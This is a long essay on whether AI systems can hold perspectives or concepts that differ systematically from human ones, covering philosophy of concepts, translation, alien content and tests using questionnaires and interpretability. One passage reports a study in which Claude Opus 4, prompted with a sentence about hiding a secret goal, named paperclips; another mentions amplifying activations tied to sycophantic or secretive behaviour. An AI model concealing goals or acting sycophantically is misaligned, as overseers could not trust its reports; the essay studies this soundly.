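# Whether AI systems can have perspectives that differ systematically from human ones, and how to test for it

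## What a different perspective would be, and what can be mistaken for one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote and answer in words that people can read. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists suspect that these systems may nonetheless group things, connect them and rank their importance in ways no person would, even where their answers look ordinary. They suspect the same of networks that classify images or play games. This matters in practice because anyone who relies on a system in an unfamiliar case has to trust how it will sort that case. It is also hard to test, because a system can give the same odd answer when it is repeating someone else's opinion, when it lacks knowledge or when the test is badly built.

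### What a perspective is

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2019), in *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding*, defines a perspective as an open-ended disposition to characterize. To characterize something is to form a rich, intuitive picture of it in which some features matter more than others. A feature can matter because it is prominent, meaning that a person notices it early and recalls it quickly, or because it is central, meaning that it explains many of the subject's other features. A politician's unusual ears, for example, may be prominent without explaining anything else about the politician. Camp's rough measure of a feature's centrality is how much a person's thinking about the subject would have to change if they stopped believing that the subject had that feature.

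A characterization concerns one subject at one time. A person's perspective produces characterizations, including those of subjects the person has not yet met. Someone who knows a friend well can often predict what the friend will think of a new colleague before the friend has any beliefs about the colleague. For this reason, Camp denies that a perspective is a set of beliefs. On her account, for instance, there is no doctrine that every political conservative must hold.

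Camp was writing about people, and feelings figure throughout her account, but its structure doesn't depend on them. For machines as well as people, a perspective can mean a stable way of dividing up, relating and weighing things that shapes judgement across many cases. This definition doesn't require experience, but it does involve concepts, which are distinctions that a person or system uses to sort cases, draw inferences or choose actions. Camp distinguishes concepts from characterizations because concepts have to stay fixed across contexts, while characterizations shift with mood and wording. But she also holds that a perspective presupposes a set of categories and so determines which things count as the same.

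On Camp's view, perspectives have no sharp borders. She thinks there is often no principled way to say whether someone holds a perspective or has only tried it on, and she prefers to describe how much perspectives overlap and how stable they are rather than call them the same or different. This is a problem for studying language models, because they can imitate almost any writer.

### Four ways of differing from people

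A system can differ from people in its judgements, its concepts, its methods or its experience. These are easy to run together.

A model might rate a white lie as a more serious wrong than most people do. If it applies the word "lie" to exactly the same acts as they do and only gives honesty more weight, it differs from them in judgement. A difference in concepts is more fundamental. A system might have no category that matches "lie" and respond instead to a distinction that covers most lies, a few jokes and certain kinds of advertisement. Its verdicts would match people's on common cases but differ on rare ones.

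*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a difference of method with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On one imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. The two programs can behave identically where air resistance is negligible and the table has an entry, but LOOK-UP fails when given a time that the table lacks. This is why it is unsafe to infer equal competence from equal results, an inference that *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls the "ascription fallacy".

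An AI system can use a different method from humans without having a different perspective. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) imagine a network that has learned a general procedure for addition unlike the human one. This network could agree with people on every sum without dividing up or weighing quantities in a strange way. A different method is relevant to perspective when it leads to different judgements in at least some cases.

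When Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, he was asking about experience. Chen and colleagues give a more everyday example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The daughter may use the word perfectly well, but she lacks the experience. Researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience, and a system could sort and weigh things in ways strange to humans whether or not it feels anything.

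### How a network learns from people

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. An image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which in an image classifier is a score for each possible label.

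A network's weights start out random and are set by training rather than by hand. For each of an enormous number of examples, training compares the network's answer with the desired one and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. As the weights change, some patterns of activation come to track regularities in the input, such as the presence of a wheel or the language of a sentence. A pattern like this is a representation if the network uses it in later computation. The programmers did not choose it and may not know that it exists.

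A language model is a network that predicts text. It receives a passage cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that this task demands more than it seems to. A model needs some procedure for multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and some grasp of ambition and divided loyalty to continue a story about a man whose former colleague asks him for a reference for a job he secretly wants himself.

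This first stage yields a base model, which will continue any document in whatever voice the document suggests. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by giving it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusting the weights to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer Anthropic, argue that this mostly refines one of the many characters, or personas, that the base model could already produce. They cite findings that representations usually keep their meaning from the base model to the finished assistant. However, they caution that representations carried over from human text may be easier to interpret than ones created in post-training, in which case researchers would mostly find the familiar kind.

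Nearly everything in a language model has a human source. This is a reason to expect human concepts in it, and equally a reason to be careful about treating a model's strange opinion as a different perspective, since somebody may have written that opinion down first.

### The same problem in infants and animals

Psychologists have long studied minds that cannot explain themselves, including those of animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk posted in January 2026, argues that scientists now ask the same questions about language models that they asked about these minds, and can reuse the methods they developed. The speaker also claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. The talk has not been peer reviewed, so this claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

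Researchers developed those methods largely in response to mistakes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes several in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, including one about Clever Hans, a German horse who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry judged his abilities genuine. Three years later the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. He had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

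A 2007 study of infants led to a longer dispute. The researchers reported that infants who had watched a puppet show reached for the puppet that helped a climber up a hill rather than the one that pushed the climber down, and concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When this group moved the bounce to the other scenes, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down, and when the climber bounced in both, they split evenly. The first team's lead author objected in 2015 that the new scenes had obscured the climber's goal. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

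Failing a test can be as misleading as passing one. Jean Piaget saw that young infants do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that before about nine months they do not understand that hidden things still exist. Many later researchers think that the infants do understand this, but either forget the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to fetch it.

### Three rival explanations

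An odd answer from a language model may echo human text or be part of a role. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in human writing about AI takeover, even though making them sounds like an unusual goal for a human. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have instilled this goal. More likely, the model drew on human writing to supply a fitting line for a character with a secret.

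An apparent difference between people and AI systems may also come from how they were tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in heavily nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular test.

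It is often unclear how much of a difference between human and model answers comes from the test. Mitchell and her colleagues gave people and models a set of grid puzzles built on simple ideas such as horizontal and vertical. People saw coloured grids, while the models received arrays of digits, each standing for a colour. On one puzzle, people nearly always described the orientation of the shapes, but Google's Gemini produced a rule about the numerical properties of the digits. This could reflect a different way of dividing up a scene, or it could result from the format, since people never saw any digits. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude also received digits and produced a rule about orientation.

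The remaining alternative explanation is that the system lacks an ability that people have. Some models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to limited capability, and explaining them doesn't require supposing that the models have a different concept of number. Sometimes the system just needs more computation. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental model that can run more or fewer rounds of internal processing before it answers. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needed larger jars because the ____ "were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

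This last explanation is easy to overuse. Counting every departure from human practice as a defect rules out a different perspective before anyone has looked for one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the primatologist Frans de Waal's word "anthropodenial" for dismissing a capacity because it does not take a recognizably human form.

### Four marks of a real difference

Many artefacts of testing disappear as soon as the wording changes, but a real difference should hold across wordings and settings. Camp applies the same standard to people, holding that a perspective is more plausibly someone's own when they show it in a wider range of contexts. For a language model, the settings should include different personas and, where researchers have access to it, the base model.

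An AI system with a different perspective should differ from people by more than people differ from one another, and that variation is larger than most people suppose. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for words in two domains, and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning in the population. Participants tended to believe, wrongly, that others shared their meanings. A model may differ from the average person and still be well within the human range, so a difference from the average is weak evidence of a different perspective.

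If a system has a different perspective, someone who understands how it sorts things should be able to predict where it will put something new. The prediction has to specify the system's answer, not just that the answer will be wrong, because a system that simply lacks an ability will also keep making mistakes.

A different perspective should also trace to something inside the system that changes the behaviour when researchers change it. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen property from a network's activations, but a probe shows only that the information is there. Chen and colleagues note a common worry about internal structure that doesn't affect what a system does. For example, a person whose brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but who kept misapplying it would hardly seem to understand it. Researchers can answer this worry with an intervention,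 a deliberate change to the activations to see whether the behaviour changes too. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers found representations that were active on passages where people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Strengthening one of them made the assistant behave in the same way.

That experiment also shows why an internal cause is not enough by itself, because roles have internal causes too. An opinion absorbed from human text is even harder to rule out. It may stay the same however the question is worded, predict new answers and respond to intervention, so only a comparison with the full range of people would show that it isn't different from human opinions.

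### A model that sorts animals oddly

Suppose a model has to sort six animals into two groups. It puts the goat with the crab and the scorpion, and the deer with the lobster and the spider. Most people would pair the goat with the deer and the crab with the lobster.

If a model sorts six animals into two groups and puts the goat, the crab and the scorpion together, it may be repeating a human category that is easy to miss, since those three are signs of the zodiac and the other three are not. To check, a researcher could add a lion and a tiger, then a bull and a buffalo. If only the lion and the bull join the goat, the model's sorting is stable and predictable, but a person who knows the zodiac could have produced it. The grouping could also come from a flaw in the test. If the goat, the crab and the scorpion came first in the list, the model may have just split the list in half, and shuffling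 the names would show that. Or the model may know too little about animals, in which case it should also have trouble with direct questions, such as which of the six have eight legs or more.

Now suppose that none of this accounts for the grouping. It persists when researchers shuffle the lists, use other languages or change the model's persona. It also appears in tasks that do not mention groups. For example, when the model reads that a new disease infects goats, it rates crabs as being at greater risk than deer. A large survey that includes zoologists, butchers, astrologers and small children finds nobody who sorts the animals this way. Researchers learn from a few dozen examples to predict where the model will put the next animal. They also find a pattern of activation that is strong for the goat and the crab and weak for the deer, and when they strengthen it for the deer, the model groups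 the deer with the crab. The three alternative explanations would then explain little of the grouping, though the researchers might still be unable to say what a goat and a crab have in common.

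## Whether there could be concepts that no human has

The researchers who cannot say what the goat and the crab have in common might eventually work it out, but philosophers have long disputed whether some concepts could stay permanently out of human reach. They have mostly considered foreign languages, superseded science and Martians. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) gave the best-known argument that nobody could ever identify a mind whose concepts differed radically from our own.

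### Davidson's argument

A conceptual scheme is the system of categories that, on a common view, a person or culture uses to organize experience. Conceptual relativists hold that schemes can differ so deeply that thoughts in one have no counterpart in another. Davidson noticed that relativists tend to explain these differences in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf wrote that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but he used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, used the vocabulary that came after a scientific revolution to describe the world of scientists before it. Davidson argued that different points of view make sense only if they can be plotted on a common set of coordinates, which relativists deny exists.

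To get beyond this suspicion, Davidson needed a test for when two conceptual schemes differ. He tied schemes to languages. If speakers of two languages can translate one into the other, they share a scheme, so a different scheme would need a language that we could not translate. We would then need some reason to call it a language at all. Davidson believed that noises nobody can translate are not speech, but he thought it worthless simply to declare this, so he set out to derive it.

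Davidson started from the link between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present themselves as believing it, and it is hard to see how an observer could attribute so specific a belief to them without understanding their words. Davidson admitted that this left the case against untranslatable languages obscure, so he asked what else could mark something as a language. He found two proposals in the writings of relativists and their allies, that a language organizes the world (or experience) or that it fits the world.

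Donald Davidson answered the proposal that a language organizes the world by comparing the world to a closet. Organizing a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and anyone told to organize the closet itself but not its contents would be bewildered. Similarly, a language can organize the world only by picking out things in it. If its speakers pick out the same things we do, we can start translating from there.

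Davidson's argument about fitting is longer. A theory that fits all possible evidence, past and future, is simply true, so an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson denied that we can understand truth in a language independently of translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the German sentence quoted on the left. Without a translation, an English speaker could not complete the statement.

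### When only part of a language resists translation

This argument builds on a thought experiment by Davidson's teacher, W. V. O. Quine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine imagined a translator working on a completely unknown language with only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings as evidence. He concluded that no translation could be uniquely correct. Davidson's version, radical interpretation, begins with the sentences that a speaker accepts as true. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither.

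Davidson illustrates the problem with sailing boats. A ketch and a yawl both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", the friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. An interpreter who knows neither the speaker's language nor the speaker's beliefs has to make such choices about all the speaker's words at once, and can do so only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Philosophers call this assumption charity, although Davidson insists that it is not optional, because without it the interpreter could not interpret the speaker at all, and so could not find any mistakes.

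Davidson considers partial failures of translation, where most of a language translates into ours and some of it does not. He grants that one language may have a simple predicate that no predicate in another language matches. He thinks we can be clear about such gaps when they are local, because we understand the language around them. So his argument excludes only a mind in which nearly every concept fails to translate into ours. It allows for a model that says ordinary things about the world and also has one category that no person shares.

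Davidson also claims that when others think differently from us, no principle or evidence can force us to say that the difference lies in their concepts rather than their beliefs. This casts doubt on the distinction between a model that has an unusual concept of lying and one that shares the human concept but has unusual beliefs about which acts meet it. Researchers who study a network have evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacked, because they can see and change its activations. If one pattern of activations caused the model's verdict in every disputed case, that might be a reason to say it has a different concept. A follower of Davidson could reply that activations need interpreting too.

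### The factor that nobody can name

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever describe a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Investigators feed a data-mining system medical files, weather patterns, economic indicators, court rulings, social media activity and traffic records. The system reports a crucial factor and lists some of the places where it occurs, including certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a familiar parasite or a disease that doctors have not named. But it might also be a cause that fits none of our categories, such as "disease" or "violence", so the investigators would not know what kind of thing to look for. Cappelen and Dever use the term "alien content" for meanings like this, which match no human meaning.

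They expect followers of Quine and Davidson to object that radical translation always yields some translation, and they have two answers. One is that we might recognize an alien activity as intelligent sorting, guided by beliefs and desires, and still find that none of our categories sort things the same way. Davidson had already conceded most of this for single predicates, so the answer weakens his position less than it seems to.

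Cappelen and Dever's other answer, which they consider more important, is that the method might not apply to AI systems at all. An interpreter looks for beliefs, desires, rational action or knowledge, and they think today's AI systems have nothing like desires and only loose analogues of beliefs. This helps their case, but Davidson could agree that the method fails and conclude that such a system has no concepts to translate. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that they therefore need another reason to credit it with content. They imagine a man named Alex who insists that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because in rocks the position of quartz crystals determines meaning. To rule out claims like Alex's, they ask what contents are for and look for something in the machine with a comparable role. In people, contents are used to explain actions and judge whether they are rational, among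 other things. Sorting cases by a distinction is a comparable role, and a machine can do it without having desires.

The data-mining example has its own weakness. Cappelen and Dever stipulate that no predicate in our language matches the factor, not even a complex one built from existing words. Yet their system uses linear regression, which multiplies each recorded quantity by a number and adds the results. People chose and named those quantities, so the sum is itself a complex predicate in human terms. It might run to thousands of entries and mean nothing to anyone who read it. That would make the factor incomprehensible in practice, which is a serious problem for the investigators, but a predicate in our language would still match it.

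### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with alien content. One, bridging, is to find a human content that corresponds to it well enough. The logician Gottlob Frege doubted that two speakers ever attach exactly the same sense to a name, but thought they could communicate if the senses they attached were close. Partial overlap can also be enough, as when a verbal description captures some of what a painting shows. When the contents are neither close nor overlapping, someone has to devise a correspondence. For example, a person who says "ouch" expresses pain, while a person who says "I am in pain" reports it, but a listener who treated every expression as a report would still follow most conversations.

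The investigators might substitute a familiar concept for the unknown factor by treating it as a kind of pollution and warning people away from it. This would work until they met a case in which the factor and pollution didn't occur together. In those cases the system's category also carries information that theirs lacks, so a familiar substitute is least reliable where the system's category would be most valuable.

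Integration means adopting a new word for the category, say "gloobish". The easy way is to let "gloobish" mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever think this gives people very little, just as someone with no Greek could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means and understand no more of Homer than before. They want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, with people relying on the machine only to attach the word to that feature. Some words in human languages already work this way. Many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still mean elms by "elm", because they rely on others who can.

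It is less clear whether people can rely on a machine in this way. Deferring to an expert may involve respecting the expert's knowledge, and an AI system may have no knowledge in the relevant sense. People could acquire the machine's meanings by interacting with it for long enough if meaning depends on causal contact among users of a word, but if meaning depends on conventions of truthfulness and trust, an AI system may be unable to take part in them. Cappelen and Dever leave this question open, and some researchers have tried out new words for machine concepts without settling it.

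### How alien the content would be

In *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Matti Eklund finds the data-mining example rather tame and compares the unknown factor to "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is either green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before that date. The word looks bizarre, but it is a predicate and combines with names as "green" does. Eklund thinks it rather obvious that languages with grue-like predicates are possible, including predicates too odd for people to learn in practice. He speculates that some human languages may contain a few predicates that would look grue-like to outsiders.

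He reserves the word "alien" for differences in structure. A language might build its sentences from parts that are neither names nor predicates nor anything else known to grammarians, or it might have no sentences that are true or false. Cappelen and Dever had suggested a similar case, in which a map-making system free to redesign its own methods ends up combining distances, dates and political relations in a single scheme that no person can read as a map. They also raised the possibility that the language model GPT-3 produced English words whose content, if any, was a set of constraints on probabilities.

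Eklund asks whether any such invention represents anything and whether it is as strange as it looks. A community could adopt the convention that two names in a row mean that their bearers are identical. The string "Socrates Plato", which looks like a sentence from another kind of mind, would then mean that Socrates is Plato, an ordinary but false claim. A strange language could also look ordinary. Some linguists believe that people acquire language through innate, language-specific structures, whereas deep learning systems use general learning mechanisms. If that is right, a model's sentences might look like English but lack its structure. Eklund calls this speculation and lists problems with it, including that a general learner could acquire the structure of English. He finds the idea more plausible for a language that AI systems developed on their own.

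Eklund believes that structurally alien languages are possible because he sees no reason why not and rejects the arguments against them. Davidson, for instance, held that no sentence works without predication, and Eklund replies that Davidson based this only on familiar languages. This kind of argument shifts the burden of proof but provides no evidence about any actual system. For someone who has to rely on a machine's sorting, the grue-like predicates that Eklund sets aside matter more than exotic grammar, because a system that sorted tumours by a grue-like category could agree with doctors for years and then suddenly start to disagree.

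### Wittgenstein's lion and Nagel's bat

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." On Cappelen and Dever's reading, we could not understand the lion because its form of life is too different from ours to give us common ground. Wittgenstein supposes that the lion has a language and makes no claim about what it feels.

Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about talking lions, which resemble people in many of the relevant ways. They consider AI systems a mixed case. A sophisticated system has no appetites or fears and no direct control of a body, so it is less like us than a lion is in those respects. But people built it for human purposes, and it can learn to do things lions don't, such as telling ducks from other birds or malignant tumours from benign ones.

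Wittgenstein's ideas can also be used to argue against alien meanings. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that words have meaning only within practices in which people challenge one another, give reasons and bear the consequences. Language models don't take part in those practices, so on his account their outputs mean whatever people take them to mean. This would rule out alien meaning in what a model writes, but the computation that produced the writing could still contain an unfamiliar distinction, because a claim about causes inside a network doesn't depend on whether the model takes part in social practices.

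Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, holds that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism. Most bats perceive the world by sonar, and Nagel sees no reason to suppose that sonar feels like anything a person can experience or imagine. He argues that a person who imagines having webbed arms and catching insects at night learns only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

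Nagel accepts, however, that human scientists can study the nervous system of bats without any comparable obstacle. They already know that bat sonar can distinguish size, shape, distance, motion and texture about as precisely as human vision can. Nagel also imagines a Martian scientist who has no understanding of visual perception. The Martian could understand lightning and rainbows as physical phenomena but could never grasp the human concepts of them, which are tied to seeing. Something similar may hold between people and machines. Nagel's argument does not rule out a researcher learning exactly which cases a network's category covers.

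In one passage Nagel went further. He thought that there may be facts humans could never represent, even if the species lasted forever, because the structure of our minds rules out the necessary concepts. This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's view, and in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) Nagel accused him of idealism. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the thesis Nagel objects to as the claim that nothing exists unless someone with mental capacities like ours could conceive that it exists. Nagel's counterexample is that if everyone had the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old, much of physics would still be true even though nobody could understand it.

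It is debatable whether Davidson held the thesis. He concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts, but also that it makes no more sense to say that everyone shares a single scheme. Nagel's argument seems to me stronger on which concepts could exist, since a limit on our ability to recognize something is a poor reason to think it doesn't exist. Davidson's argument is more relevant to testing. Researchers could detect a concept only if it affected how a system sorts, infers or acts, and it would then appear as the kind of local gap Davidson allowed.

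### Counting the properties that no description reaches

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use the term "xeno-representation" for a representation that a model uses and for which no adequate human concept exists. They try to show mathematically that such representations could exist by comparing the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions.

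At a given point in its computation, a network is in a state z = (z₁, …, zₘ), where each zᵢ is one activation. Call the set of all possible states Z. A property of states, such as "the model is representing Paris", corresponds to the subset of Z containing the states that have it. Every description of a property is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. Someone could list all such strings in order of length. A set is countable if a list like this can include every member, so the set of descriptions is countable.

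If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, Z is infinite, and a theorem of Georg Cantor's shows that no list can cover all the subsets of Z. If the describable properties are D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, and s₁, s₂, s₃, … is an endless series of different states, we can define a property N of the network's states such that each sₙ has N exactly when it lacks Dₙ. N differs from D₁ on s₁, from D₂ on s₂, and so on, so no description on the list picks it out. A person who could refer to the whole list could describe N, but the properties describable in their richer language would also form a list, and other properties would be missing from it.

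This proves nothing about what a trained model uses. The same reasoning shows that a tabletop has uncountably many regions that no one can describe, even though a tabletop has no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most subsets of Z are arbitrary cuts rather than representations, and that only experiments can show whether trained models have any representations outside human concepts. They could concede more, because a real network consists of a finite number of weights, stored to a finite precision, and a finite set of rules for using them. These weights and rules are a finite description of every distinction the network makes, so no actual network uses the indescribable properties in Cantor's gap.

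For real networks, Pierucci and colleagues argue from the length of descriptions. A network with N possible states has 2ᴺ possible properties. Ten on-off units have 1,024 possible states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so they can cover fewer than one property in 16 million. Someone could describe any of the others by listing the states that have it, but in a large network the list would be far too long to write down.

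Even this is weaker than it looks, because training doesn't pick properties at random. A concept can also have a long description without being alien to people. A rule that used pixels to tell pictures of dogs from all other pictures would be enormous, yet small children have the concept of a dog. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an "echoid", a feature that makes distant words in a text more likely to share a letter. It would be an odd thing for a model to track, but anyone can understand it. A concept would be beyond people only if its description were too long to take in and they also couldn't learn it from examples.

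The same caution applies to Pierucci and colleagues' most vivid illustration, the halfway point between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. People have no idea what that would be. In a network, the two ideas may correspond to two lists of activations, and averaging them gives a definite midpoint, as it would for any two lists. As Pierucci and colleagues say, the midpoint matters only if the model uses it. Whether it does is a question for the experimental search for xeno-representations.

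### Whether tasks or the world shape concepts

Showing that an AI could have concepts no human has doesn't settle whether trained systems do. One reason to expect them is the view that concepts are tools, and that a system with different tasks will develop different ones. Human languages provide mild examples. As Pierucci and colleagues note, Russian has separate words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, and English and Korean divide up motion differently. They also cite experiments in which AI agents that had to cooperate developed their own codes, some of which worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. In another experiment, agents that had first learned human language drifted away from it when their reward depended only on success at a task. These results show that a code can be useful to machines even if people can't read it. They are weaker evidence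 of concepts that no human has, because an unfamiliar code can express familiar distinctions.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has defended the opposite expectation, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure summarize almost everything about them that matters at a distance. Wentworth proposes that most of the world can be summarized in this way, and that a wide range of minds will therefore arrive at roughly the same summaries, including many everyday human concepts. Nagel's bats fit the proposal rather well, because they use a sense that no human has to pick out size, shape and distance, which humans also have concepts for.

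The hypothesis is most convincing where people and machines have to predict the same things at the same scale, and less convincing for systems with other tasks. A language model predicts tokens, and distinctions among tokens that help with this may be of no use to any reader. Researchers have measured how far separately trained models converge, but convergence would not settle the matter because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models could converge on a distinction that people lack. Researchers who look inside models keep finding familiar concepts, but this is weak evidence that unfamiliar ones are absent, since many of their methods start from a human label and search for something that matches it.

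The two expectations are compatible. The world may contain far more regularities than any one creature has a use for, so that a system's tasks determine which ones it picks up. And a summary can be much smaller than the data and still be too large for a person to grasp. Fifty numbers are far fewer than a country's medical and traffic records contain, but nobody can keep track of how fifty numbers vary together. The factor behind the falling lifespans might be a real regularity of this kind, which any sufficiently large system would find in the same records but no investigator could hold in mind.

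## Questionnaires on opinions and values

A questionnaire can show how a model weighs things that people also weigh, such as loyalty against honesty or one life against five. It is unlikely to reveal a concept that no investigator could hold in mind, because people write the questions in their own terms. The method takes little effort. A researcher can put a question to a model a thousand times in an afternoon, and many questions already have answers from tens of thousands of people to compare with the model's.

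### Which people to compare a model with

Most researchers borrow instruments designed for people. The World Values Survey covers religion, family, trust and politics in dozens of countries. The Political Compass Test, which *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses, has 62 statements and places the respondent on an economic and a social axis. Other researchers use moral dilemmas or make the model choose between two outcomes. Some models decline at first. When ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet replied that an AI has no moral preferences, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up telling them to pick one of the options, so some of its data are answers the models had at first refused to give.

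A language model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers therefore often ask a question many times, in separate conversations, and compare the share of each answer with the shares among people. This comparison can mislead because it treats repeated answers from one model like answers from many people. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models broadly agreed with people in favouring humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences were more uncompromising. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer one outcome and a model picks it in 98 runs out of 100. The model looks more extreme than people, but each person in that 70 per cent might also pick it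 every time.

How closely an AI's answers match human ones also depends on which people it is compared with. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT to each World Values Survey question with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The match between GPT's answers and a country's average answers tended to be worse the more the country differed culturally from the United States (a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

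Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a sorting task. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or with shampoo because people use them together. Westerners tend to pair by category, and many other populations pair by use. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. A researcher who had compared GPT only with Ethiopians might have concluded that it grouped things in a strange, machine-like way.

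Another result from Atari and colleagues is harder to trace to Western text. They reduced the survey to the combinations of questions on which countries vary most. GPT resembled Western countries on the two most important combinations but was an outlier from every country on the third and fourth. It may have had a mixture of opinions that no population has, though a model trained on text from many places could produce such a mixture by blending the opinions in that text. The comparison was also with national averages, so some individuals might hold the same mixture.

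According to the investor Tunguz, *The Economist* later gave the World Values Survey to 25 recent models and found most of them in the half of the map that stands for self-expression and individualism, as Atari and colleagues would have expected. The models were also surprisingly far from one another, which makes it harder to speak of a single machine view.

In these studies the models answered for themselves. Other researchers ask a model to answer as a person from a particular country would, which tests its knowledge of people more than its own opinions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, unlike the human data. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had small, openly available models fill in a moral questionnaire on behalf of 19 populations. One version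 of Meta's Llama barely distinguished between countries on loyalty and authority, where people differ most. However, a similar-sized model from the Chinese Qwen family gave statistically distinct answers for different populations on 34 of the 36 items, so not all models give such similar answers across countries. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a more recent study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. Ignorance about people explains these mistakes at least as well as a different perspective does.

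### How often an answer survives rewording

Many of the answers that models give to questionnaires change with the wording. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that had used the Political Compass Test and found that most forced models to choose one of the listed options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also depended on how researchers forced the choice, how the questions were phrased and whether the models could reply at length. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that just replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not be upheld.

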